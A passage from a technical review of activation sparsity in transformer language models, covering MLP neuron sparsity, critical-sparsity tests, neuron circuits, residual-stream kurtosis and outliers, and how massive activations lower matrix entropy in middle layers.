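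With $c = 2 \times 10^{-5}$, the average number of active neurons per token fell from 911 to 29, or about 0.5% of the layer. Over all 28 layers, this comes to about 810 active neurons per token, less than half the stream's 2,048 dimensions. The average was lower in larger models, falling from 39 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 24 in one with 2 billion, although their layers had the same width.

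Sparsity made the model slightly but measurably worse. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%, which Cetin and colleagues regard as random variation. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose from 2.255 to 2.297. This means the sparse model gives the correct token about 4% less probability on (geometric) average. A model with the smoother SiLU function instead of ReLU did better than both, with 47.1% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 2.240.

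The penalty cannot be made much stronger. In Cetin and colleagues' comparison of MLP types, accuracy at $c = 3 \times 10^{-5}$ is 44.8%, about 1.5 points below that of the model without a penalty, although they write that task performance is maintained up to that setting. At $c = 10^{-4}$, the strongest setting they tried, less than one neuron per layer was active on average.

A low average could also come from a layer that uses the same few neurons for every token, which would not be a fully sparse code. Cetin and colleagues tracked dead neurons, meaning those that stay at zero for a whole training step of about a million tokens. If all 5,632 neurons fired equally often, each would fire about 5,400 times per step, but over 30% did not fire. That still leaves about 3,900 live neurons, with an average of only 29 active per token, so the dead neurons cannot account for the sparsity. A second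 run supports this. After every step, the researchers mixed a little random noise into the gate weights of neurons that had not fired. Almost no neurons stayed dead, the average remained at 29, and accuracy was 46.6%.

A neuron counts as alive if it fires even once in a million tokens. Cetin and colleagues also mention that the active neurons are highly correlated within a text. Live neurons may therefore differ greatly in how often they fire, which an average count cannot show.

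The number of active neurons also varies widely between tokens. In most layers, the highest count for a single token was more than ten times the average. Fragments of web links, such as "doi" and "gov", activated the fewest neurons, along with "doesn" and "couldn", after which the next token is easy to guess. "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde" were among the tokens that activated the most. Tokens in the first few positions of a text also activated far more neurons than later ones. Cetin and colleagues suggest that the model does more computation when a token carries more information or when there is little context.

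The timing of the penalty matters too. In another run, the penalty was absent for the first 5,000 steps and then rose over the next 5,000 to 15 times its usual level. The model ended with 108 active neurons per layer instead of 29, and the number was rising during training. A network that has first learned to predict with many neurons apparently does not reach the sparsest solution available. The 911-neuron model is therefore the better guide to how ReLU transformers behave by default, since the 29-neuron model shows what is possible under the penalty.

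### When no neuron is exactly off

Neither count applies directly to Llama, Qwen or Gemma, three widely used families of open models. Their gates use smooth functions:

$$\text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. For negative inputs both functions return small negative numbers. SiLU gives about −0.14 for an input of −3 and −0.0005 for an input of −10. By exact count, all 5,632 neurons per layer were active in the SiLU model that Cetin and colleagues trained. A small gate value does not guarantee a small neuron either, because the other factor can be large. A gate of −0.14 times an up-projection of 10 gives −1.4.

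"Active" therefore needs either a threshold or a test of how many activations one can remove. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) uses a test. For each token and layer, the test keeps the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a fraction $p$ of the total, and sets the rest to zero. With activations of 6, 2, 1 and 1 and $p = 0.8$, it keeps the 6 and the 2 and sets the other two to zero. The paper applies the same $p$ to every layer at once, runs the model on nine benchmarks, and repeats this for other values of $p$. The critical sparsity is the largest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

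The critical sparsity was 51.9% for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and 74.1% for those of Gemma 3 27B. The table lists these figures beside the exact counts.

| Model | Nonlinearity | Test | Neurons per layer | Share at zero | Neurons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | squared ReLU | exact zeros | 21,504 | 92.7% | about 1,560 |
| Cetin 1.5B, no penalty | gated ReLU | exact zeros | 5,632 | 83.8% | 911 |
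| Cetin 1.5B, with penalty | gated ReLU | exact zeros | 5,632 | 99.5% | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | gated SiLU | 99% of accuracy kept | 14,336 | 51.9% | about 6,900 |
| Gemma 3 27B | gated GELU | 99% of accuracy kept | 21,504 | 74.1% | about 5,570 |

The two tests measure different things, but their results can be compared because removing a neuron that is already zero changes nothing. A ReLU model's critical sparsity must therefore be at least as high as its share of exact zeros. Nemotron-H would score at least 92.7% on the critical sparsity test, compared with 74.1% for Gemma 3 27B, which has MLPs of the same width. On this evidence, the smooth gated models are much less sparse than the ReLU models, though they also differ in training and architecture.

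A critical sparsity of 50% is weak evidence for a sparse code. A vector of independent Gaussian numbers is dense, but zeroing the half of its entries with the smallest magnitudes removes only about 7% of its energy, so a network might well still work after such a loss. Zeroing 74% would remove about 26%, which makes the Gemma result harder to explain this way.

Szatkowski and colleagues ran the same test on the up-projection $W_{\text{up}}\,x$, which has not passed through any nonlinearity and so has no obvious reason to be sparse. In Llama 3.1 8B, its critical sparsity was 30.5%, compared with 28.0% for the gate and 51.9% for their product. The SiLU alone therefore leaves the gate no sparser than a linear output. Multiplication may account for some of the product's higher sparsity. The product of two independent Gaussian variables has a kurtosis of 9, compared with 3 for each factor, so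 more of its values lie near zero and a few are very large.

The sparsity figures could also be too low. Szatkowski and colleagues call them a lower bound because a rule fitted to each layer might remove more neurons at the same accuracy. They compared their rule with one that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and found nearly the same trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. However, rules based on magnitude are less reliable where massive activations occur, because a few enormous entries can make up most of the total and leave everything else below the cutoff. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect this explains some unusually high sparsity readings for the gates of Gemma 3 27B.

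Larger models tend to have a higher critical sparsity. In the Gemma 3 family it rises steadily from 50.2% at 1 billion parameters to 74.1% at 27 billion, while the Qwen 2.5 models follow the trend less regularly. The number of neurons left active per layer also grows, from about 3,440 in the smallest Gemma to about 5,570 in the largest, because the layers get wider. Instruction tuning raised critical sparsity to 84.1% for Gemma 3 27B and 62.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Critical sparsity also depends on the benchmark, so a single percentage for a model is an average over tasks that need different numbers of neurons.

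Many recent large models have a coarser kind of sparsity built in. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight of its 128 experts per token, so at least 93.75% of a layer's MLP neurons are inactive for that token, whatever the nonlinearity. This follows from the design and does not show that training favours sparsity. However, Szatkowski and colleagues tested neurons within the experts and found that these also had a critical sparsity at least comparable to that of ordinary models. The share of active neurons in a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on whether one counts the neurons of all the experts or only of those that ran.

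### The middle layers are the least sparse

Averages over a whole model do not show what happens in its middle layers. For Nemotron-H, Zhu and colleagues list seven of the MLPs by their position among the 52 blocks:

| Block | 1 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 32 | 47 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | 97.2% | 93.4% | 95.9% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 96.2% | 93.6% |

Block 27, almost exactly halfway through the model, has the densest of the seven MLPs measured. On average, about 2,900 of its neurons are active per token, nearly five times as many as in block 1. Measurements of the other 17 MLPs could show a different pattern across depth.

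Cetin and colleagues measured how many neurons were active in each layer. In the 28-layer model without a penalty, the first few layers were the least active, and the number of active neurons peaked around layer 13. With the recommended penalty, the first two layers were the least active, and the peak moved to around layer 6. The strongest penalty produced two peaks, one around the second layer and one in the last.

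They connect the peak to earlier work suggesting that models do much of their reasoning and knowledge retrieval at these depths, which would explain why more neurons are active in the middle layers. But the peak moves by about seven layers when the penalty changes, so either the penalty moves this computation to earlier layers or the number of active neurons also depends on something else. A test would have to locate fact retrieval in both models independently and check whether it moves with the peak.

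There is less evidence on how sparsity varies with depth for smooth gated units. Szatkowski and colleagues' clearest results are for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it one token at a time. On a programming benchmark, its critical sparsity averaged around 80% and was highest in the earliest and latest layers and slightly lower in the middle. In Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, a given $p$ removed similar shares of neurons across the middle layers. This is little evidence of how many neurons each layer could lose, because the researchers applied the rule to all layers together.

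### Small circuits of neurons

Another argument for sparsity comes from counting the neurons that matter for a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and recorded $d$, its score for "have" minus its score for "has".

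A circuit here is a set of MLP neurons, and the same neuron at two token positions counts as two members. To test a circuit, the researchers fixed all other MLP neurons at their average values over the dataset and let the circuit's neurons respond to the sentence as usual. They then computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{d_{\text{circuit}} - d_{\text{none}}}{d_{\text{all}} - d_{\text{none}}}$$

where the subscripts state which MLP neurons were free to respond. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the whole effect of the MLP neurons on $d$. In the reverse test, the circuit's neurons are the fixed ones and all the others are free, and the value should be near 0.

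To find a circuit, they compared each sentence with a version in which the subject, and therefore the verb, switched between singular and plural. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the two versions, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects $d$. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest scores. With the best method of estimating the effect, about 200 neurons came close to the ideal value on both tests, using sentences that had not been used to select the neurons. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a five-word prompt has over two million combinations of neuron and position.

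The researchers also built circuits from the MLP's outputs, which are the coordinates of the vector after $W_{\text{out}}$ maps it back to the stream's width. These circuits had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons. The outputs are only a linear transformation of the neurons' activations, so the difference is good evidence that the neurons' axes are special, as the argument about privileged bases predicts. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave the same pattern. Circuits of neurons were also about as small as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, the main alternative to neurons as a unit of analysis.

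Many of the neurons they found respond to grammatical number. One in layer 17 of 32 fires on plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 fires before forms of "be". The relevant neurons are generally in middle layers at the subject and the word after it, but are in very late layers at the last word before the verb. A gated SiLU neuron can also have two unrelated uses, since it can take large values of either sign. One in layer 19 is negative for plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, for forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese.

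Single neurons can have large effects. In the chat-trained version of the model, Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any one of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. Scaling one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

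None of this shows that few neurons are active. A layer could have 10,000 neurons that are all strongly active for every sentence, with only ten changing their activation when the subject goes from singular to plural. The circuit for agreement would then have ten neurons, but L0 would be 10,000. The sparse probes of 2023 don't show this either, because a property may be readable from a few neurons while thousands of others are active for other reasons.

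The method of testing circuits widens the gap, because fixing a neuron at its average does not turn it off. The averages still supply everything the test sentences have in common, such as being in English and having a verb come next. Arora and colleagues also tried setting the neurons outside the circuit to zero, in a variant that selects neurons without comparing paired sentences. The MLP activations again gave the smallest circuits, but the figure of 200 comes from the tests with averages.

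Szatkowski and colleagues found that the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, needed about 6,900 neurons per layer for each token to keep 99% of its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. That is about 220,000 neurons over its 32 layers, roughly a thousand times the size of the agreement circuit. The two findings are compatible because processing a sentence involves far more than determining whether its subject is plural. If the model made a thousand such distinctions and each used its own 200 neurons, it would need 200,000.

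## The case that few residual-stream coordinates carry the signal

The case for treating residual-stream coordinates as channels is weaker than the case for MLP neurons, because the architecture does not distinguish coordinates from other directions in the stream. The argument for treating them as channels is that training does distinguish them, since a few coordinates in trained models are far larger than the others. Some researchers go further and read content from individual coordinates, or find that activity concentrates on fewer coordinates when a question is hard. If they are right, the stream is sparse in its own coordinates, and one can measure this sparsity without learning a dictionary.

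### Two kinds of kurtosis

The main evidence that training favours the stream's axes is high kurtosis, which Elhage and colleagues removed with a random rotation. Two later studies compute kurtosis in different ways, and the difference matters for sparsity. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, take one token's vector $x$, with $d$ coordinates and average $\mu$, and compute

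$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \mu)^2\right)^2}$$

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first work out the typical size $s_j$ of each coordinate over $n$ tokens, and then compare the coordinates:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_{t,j}^2}, \qquad K = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

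$K$ is 1 if all coordinates have the same typical size and $d$ if one coordinate holds all the energy. The per-token value $\kappa$ is high whenever a vector has a few large entries, whereas $K$ is high only if the same few coordinates hold most of the energy of the whole set. With 1,000 coordinates the two measures give:

| Set of vectors | $\kappa$ (per token) | $K$ (across tokens) |
|---|---|---|
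| One-hot, spread evenly over all coordinates | about 1,000 | 1 |
| Multiples of one fixed one-hot vector | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Independent Gaussian entries | about 3 | about 1 |

A sparse code in the full sense would combine a high $\kappa$ with a low $K$, but trained transformers tend to have high values of both. He and colleagues saw $K$ peak above 1,000 in layer 2 of a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, and average more than 600 across the layers of a standard model with 7 billion. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were extreme in GPT-2 and Llama models whatever the text.

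He and colleagues also derive an identity that connects $K$ to dimension. Let $X$ hold one token's vector per row, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,K + \sum_{i \neq j} (X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{t,u} (XX^{\top})_{tu}^2$$

The right-hand side is large when the vectors of different tokens point in similar directions. It also equals $n^2d^2$ divided by the participation ratio of the uncentred vectors. The second term on the left cannot be negative, so dropping it gives

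$$\text{participation ratio} \leq \frac{d}{K}$$

In a residual stream with 2,000 coordinates, a kurtosis $K$ of 1,000 means the participation ratio is at most 2. High kurtosis of this kind is therefore evidence that the uncentred vectors are low-dimensional, not that different inputs use different coordinates.

### Why some coordinates grow

Elhage and colleagues suspected the optimizer Adam after ruling out rounding in finite-precision arithmetic and the normalization layers. Adam changes each weight by

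$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ a running average of the squared gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a small constant. On the first step, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is just the gradient's sign. If two weights have the gradient (3, 4), Adam moves them along (1, 1). If one rotates the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which in the original axes is (0.6, 0.8). Plain gradient descent moves along (0.6, 0.8) in both cases.

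Experiments support this explanation. Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with several optimizers and measured a $\kappa$ of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, and about 3 with gradient descent. RMSProp keeps Adam's rescaling but not its averaging of the gradient. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports the same contrast in a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. Co-author Diego Caples explains that gradient descent neither favors nor opposes features that line up with the axes, and random initial weights are very unlikely to produce them. He guesses that a model trained with Adam first and gradient descent afterwards would keep its special axes.

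The models trained with gradient descent also predicted worse, so their low kurtosis might only mean that they had learned less. Optimizers that run Adam along rotated axes avoid this problem. With one such optimizer and a small change to attention, Kaul et al. reduced $\kappa$ from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. He et al. used SOAP, which computes its rotation from the gradients during training. In a 125-million-parameter model, replacing Adam with SOAP lowered $K$ from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.40 to 14.80.

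Adam is not the whole cause, as *Content Based Privilege Transformer Residual Streams* also cautions. He et al. found large outliers with every type of normalization they tried, including one that treats all directions alike. They then kept Adam but removed the normalization layers, with other changes to keep training stable. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model had a $K$ below 10 and learned as well as the standard one. Normalization therefore seems to make the outliers grow, while Adam seems to align them with the axes. Lowering the learning rate also reduced the outliers, as did raising $\epsilon$, which weakens Adam's rescaling.

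Like the rotated models that Elhage and colleagues trained, these models lack the large coordinates and predict just as well. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the text.

### Reading coordinates by their signs

The coordinates could still carry meaning in some way that does not depend on their size. Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, proposes that each coordinate's sign encodes content and its magnitude encodes confidence. To find the signs that stand for a category such as animals, he uses this procedure:

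1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and store the stream vector at one layer.
2. Choose 50 tokens that belong to the category.
3. For each coordinate, compare how often it is positive for these tokens with how often it is positive for the whole vocabulary.
4. Keep the coordinates that separate the category well, and note the sign each one usually has for it.
5. Score any other token by the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign.

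The AUC measures separation as the probability that a random member of the category scores above a random non-member, with ties counted as half. A useless coordinate has an AUC of 0.5. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animals and 40% of the vocabulary has an AUC of (1 + 0.9 − 0.4)/2 = 0.75, which is the usual threshold for keeping a coordinate.

Nalagatla tested 175 categories on four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The best single coordinate had an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.84, depending on the model, and the combined score reached 0.975 to 0.993. A trained linear classifier scored only about 0.02 higher on the model where he compared them. The method found hardly any categories in models with random weights.

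Even if this account is right, it describes a dense code. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, features that Nalagatla found without labels each used about 900 of 2,560 coordinates, and in the 32-billion-parameter model about 2,800 of 5,120. Every coordinate has a sign for every token, so none is ever inactive.

It is also unclear that the method depends on the model's own axes. Suppose one rotates all the vectors at random. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ then agree in sign on an average share of

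$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

of their coordinates. For 60 degrees this is two thirds, and with 2,560 coordinates the typical error is about one percentage point. Counting sign agreements is thus a good way to estimate the angle between two vectors on almost any set of axes. If tokens of one category point in similar directions, sign counting can detect this whether or not single coordinates mean anything.

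The same problem affects a test of next-token prediction. Nalagatla replaced every number in the final vector with its sign and found that the target token stayed among the top five for 60% to 93% of prompts. But the sign pattern of any long Gaussian vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the vector. He also found that the signs of the 800 largest coordinates worked better than all the signs, and interpreted the small coordinates as noise. In a Gaussian vector with 2,560 entries, the signs of the largest 800 have a similarity of 0.86 with the vector, so this improvement could also occur without special structure.

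Nalagatla also argues that coordinates are independent, because the signs of two coordinates share less than 0.006 bits of information on average. The average for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model is 0.0014 bits, the amount two balanced signs share if they agree about 52% of the time instead of 50%. But a feature active for one token in a thousand barely changes such an average, even if it shifts hundreds of coordinates together.

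Nalagatla used random weights, random token sets and random signs as controls, but none of these shows whether single coordinates are special or the features are ordinary directions. Randomly rotating the stored vectors before the other steps would test this. If the AUC of the best single coordinate then fell from about 0.80 towards 0.64–0.69, the top of the range for randomly chosen sets of tokens, single coordinates would be special. Otherwise, the features would be ordinary directions.

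His causal test has the same limitation. When he flipped the signs that mark a category during a forward pass, the logits of its tokens (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities) usually dropped by about 5 to 24. Flipping an equal number of random coordinates had much less effect. But flipping one coordinate or a small group had no effect, and the logits fell only after he had flipped roughly 200 to 500. Flipping that many moves the vector a long way against the category's overall direction, so the result is evidence that the direction affects the model's output, though it provides little evidence about any one coordinate.

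### Harder questions and concentrated vectors

Jin and colleagues make a different claim, which does concern sparsity: the harder the task, the fewer coordinates hold most of the energy. They take the last layer's vector for the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and ask for the answer without written-out reasoning. Their main measure is Top-k Energy, the share of squared activation in the largest k% of coordinates. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters and Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion, and varied difficulty in four ways:

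- **Reasoning:** mathematics problems with difficulty ratings, from the collections MATH-500 and DeepMath-103K.
- **Answer choices:** multiple-choice questions with 10, 15 or 20 options, where the added options are plausible but wrong.
- **Conflicting knowledge:** questions preceded by a text that contradicts what the model learned in training, such as one that swaps "variable" for "random variable" in a definition.
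- **Context length:** the same question after a background text of about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

Concentration rose with difficulty in all four. For example, a contradictory text raised Top-10% Energy by about 0.05 in Qwen2.5-3B. The increase appeared consistently across models and in almost all of the 14 subjects in the multiple-choice test.

The main correlations come from MATH-500, which sorts 500 problems into five difficulty levels. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between level and the average sparsity at each level was stronger than 0.89 on each of three measures. With only five points, unrelated quantities reach 0.88 in either direction about one time in 20. Averaging also hides the variation among problems at the same level, so a correlation of 0.27 across single problems would rise to about 0.94 across the averages if each level had 100 problems.

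DeepMath-103K gives a better idea of how weak the relationship is for single problems. Jin and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-119}$ for Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 problems, but with so many problems a correlation of 0.23 is enough for that. For two smaller models they list the correlations themselves:

| Model and layer | Correlation of difficulty with Top-10% Energy | Share of variance explained |
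|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.130 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.271 | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.089 | 0.8% |

If difficulty and concentration were both roughly Gaussian, the harder of two random problems would have the more concentrated vector 54% of the time in the 3B model and 59% in the 1.5B model. Harder problems do have more concentrated vectors on average, but a single vector is little help in judging how hard its problem is.

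Jin and colleagues also used sparsity to pick worked examples of matching difficulty for a prompt. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% using an established method of choosing examples. The difference is seven problems out of 500, too small to show that the sparsity signal helped.

Difficulty may not be what changes in all of these tests. Adding answer choices or background text also makes the prompt longer. In another test, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Jin and colleagues put different texts before simple questions, such as the colour of a mango's flesh. Top-10% Energy was 0.672 after a related fact, 0.694 after a false statement, and 0.820 after a single random word. The random word had by far the largest effect, although it hardly makes the question harder. They attribute this to distance from the training data, which is different from difficulty.

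These values are well above the Gaussian baseline of 0.44, so the vectors really are concentrated. Outlier coordinates could account for nearly all of it. Suppose a handful of coordinates hold a share $f$ of the energy and the rest look Gaussian. Then

$$\text{Top-10\%} \approx f + 0.44\,(1-f), \qquad \text{Top-5\%} \approx f + 0.28\,(1-f)$$

For the related fact, a Top-10% Energy of 0.672 implies that $f$ is about 0.41, which predicts a Top-5% Energy of 0.58. The measured value was 0.57. For the random word, $f$ is about 0.68, the prediction is 0.77 and the measured value was 0.76. Other distributions might fit too, but these numbers are what one would expect if a few outliers grew while the other coordinates stayed dense. (The effective ranks in the same comparison are no help. They range from 0.60 to 0.68, but the formula that Jin and colleagues give cannot exceed 0.39 for a vector with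 a Top-10% Energy of 0.672.)

A single coordinate can behave unusually in a trained model. *Finding the Uncertainty Vector in GPT2-Scale Transformers* singles out coordinate 275 of one model's residual stream. If such a coordinate grew with the model's uncertainty, harder questions would raise Top-k Energy without the rest of the vector becoming sparser. One could check this by removing the coordinates that are large for every input and measuring the rest again.

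### Concentration during training

To explain the effect, Jin and colleagues turn to the transformers they trained from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph. Each fact in the graph links two entities by a relation, and rules determine which further facts follow. For example, if $x$ has relation 1 to $y$, and $y$ has relation 2 to $z$, then $x$ has relation 3 to $z$. Given the first entity and the relation, the model predicts the second entity. The easy test set contains facts from training, while the medium and hard sets contain facts the model has to infer.

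In the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, Top-10% Energy rose and fell much as Top-5% Energy did. It peaked at 0.483 and ended at 0.442, again close to the Gaussian baseline. Accuracy climbed from about 10% to over 60% during the rise and then settled around 75%. Jin and colleagues argue that only inputs the model has mastered go through the later consolidation, so unfamiliar ones stay sparser.

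But the differences between the test sets are tiny. After 2,500 steps, Top-10% Energy was 0.457 on the easy set, 0.459 on the medium one and 0.462 on the hard one. Jin and colleagues found no clear pattern in models with up to 0.17 billion parameters, which they attribute to the models' limited capacity. The hard set is also unusual because its facts follow from short rules that often allow several correct answers, so its slightly higher concentration might reflect this ambiguity instead of unfamiliarity.

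Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, but it does not fit the experiment well. They prove that in a simplified model, the average absolute activation can first fall and then rise. The fall comes from weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, but they trained the knowledge-graph models without it. Unlike Top-k Energy, the average absolute activation also depends on scale, so halving every entry of a vector halves it. The later rise in the proof comes from examples that remain hard, whereas the explanation for the experiment relies on inputs that the model has mastered.

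### Weaker effects in the middle layers

Jin and colleagues chose the last layer because the effect was clearest there. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, vectors were slightly less concentrated for harder mathematics problems. In context-length tests on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the intermediate layers changed little and only the final layers diverged. The relationship between difficulty and sparsity therefore appears mostly in the last layer's vector, from which the model predicts its next token.

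Results for signs depend on the model. In Gemma 3-4B, Nalagatla found at least one coordinate with an AUC of 0.75 or more for 87% of categories in the embeddings and 78% at the last of 34 layers. At the layers he tested from 4 to 20, the share was only 29% to 39%. In Mistral 7B, it was 96% or higher at every layer he tested from 4 onwards. The meaning of a coordinate also changes with depth, since the sets of coordinates that mark a category in two distant layers overlap no more than expected by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has 64 layers, flipping a category's signs suppressed it at layer 60 but not at layer 48. He suggests that later layers restore the signs from earlier context.

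Outlier coordinates vary differently with depth. He et al. found that the most extreme values of $K$ rarely occur in the final layers, so a middle layer can have a few very large coordinates whose share of the energy hardly depends on how hard the question is.

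## The case that a few directions dominate the middle layers

A few very large coordinates can make the residual stream low-dimensional without making it a sparse code. Several groups of researchers argue that the vectors for a prompt's tokens start out spread over many directions, concentrate in a few of them in the middle layers, and spread out again near the end of the model. The usual measures of dimension strongly support this, but a single very long vector can produce the same measurements.

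### The entropy valley

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, computed the matrix-based entropy of single prompts at every layer. This entropy is low when a few directions hold most of the energy. In the 24-layer Pythia 410M, it drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. This dip, called the compression valley, deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models, up to the largest they tested, which had 1 billion parameters.

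Other kinds of model have a weaker entropy valley or none. Entropy stays high throughout BERT, which processes a whole text at once and fills in missing words. Mamba, which has no attention, has a fairly flat curve. An image transformer trained to predict the next patch of a picture does have a valley, so Skean and colleagues attribute the effect to training on next-item prediction.

They interpret the valley as useful compression, with the middle layers discarding noise and keeping what matters. Their main evidence comes from 32 embedding tasks, which test how well a single vector per text works for jobs such as classification or clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final layer, and the average gain ranged from 2% to 16%.

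This evidence links the valley to performance only loosely. Intermediate layers also beat the last layer in BERT and Mamba, although neither has a deep valley. Skean and colleagues correlated several measures with task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M, and the three that stood out capture other properties, such as how sharply the path through successive token vectors bends.

### A few enormous numbers

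Massive activations offer a more specific explanation of the valley. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a number in the residual stream massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the vectors for a short prompt contain about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2. The four largest (2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477) together account for more than 95% of the prompt's energy.

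Massive activations appear in fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B they are always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-7B they appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, so the "middle layers" in this case are almost the whole model.

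Outlier dimensions differ from massive activations. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is moderately large for many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a huge value for very few. Sun and colleagues looked for coordinates whose magnitude exceeded 6 for more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of the layers. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. Either phenomenon can raise the kurtosis across tokens that He and colleagues measured, so one can't tell from a high value which is present.

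Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced how massive activations arise in Qwen3-4B. Until layer 7, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. In that layer, the normalization step before the MLP amplifies the first token far more than the rest, because its vector is concentrated in coordinates that the step weights heavily. The MLP amplifies the result again and adds it to the residual stream. Later layers add little by comparison, so the vector keeps its length and direction through the middle layers. Its direction is nearly the same for every prompt.

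The leading explanation for why models learn this involves attention. An attention head's weights over the available tokens must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In many heads, most of it goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. If the head reads almost nothing from the sink, attending to it has almost no effect. A massive activation gives the sink a fixed direction that heads can detect. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations from layer 3, immediately after those activations appear.

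To test how much the model depends on these values, Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B to zero and let the rest of the computation continue. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, and the model's prediction error became too large to compute. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. When they instead set the massive activations to their average values over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94%, compared with 68.95% originally. This suggests that the model depends on these activations even though they contain almost no information about the particular text.

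### How one vector lowers the entropy

The bound that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved, $\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$, explains why a massive activation is enough to produce low entropy. Its proof is short. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $x_i$ the others. Over all directions $v$,

$$\sigma_1^2 = \max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (x_i \cdot v)^2$$

so any one direction gives a lower bound. The proof tries the direction of $x_0$. The first token contributes its whole squared length, $M$. Each other token contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is its angle to $x_0$, and these contributions add up to the fraction $\alpha$ of the other tokens' energy $R$. Dividing the bound by the total energy gives a minimum share $p$ for the top direction, and this limits the entropy:

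$$p = \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}, \qquad H \leq -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

Here $r$ is the number of nonzero singular values. The entropy reaches this limit if the top direction's share is exactly $p$ and the other $r-1$ directions split the rest equally.

For example, take 100 tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. Each direction holds 1% of the energy, so the entropy is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. Now make one vector 100 times longer. Its energy is 10,000, while the other 99 vectors have a total energy of 99. The long vector's direction holds 99.0% of the energy, and the entropy becomes

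$$H = -\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}099}\log\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}099} + \frac{99}{10{,}099}\log 10{,}099 \approx 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$$

The effective rank has fallen from 100 to about 1.1, although 99 of the 100 vectors are unchanged. Measured on their own, those 99 still have an entropy of about 4.6 nats.

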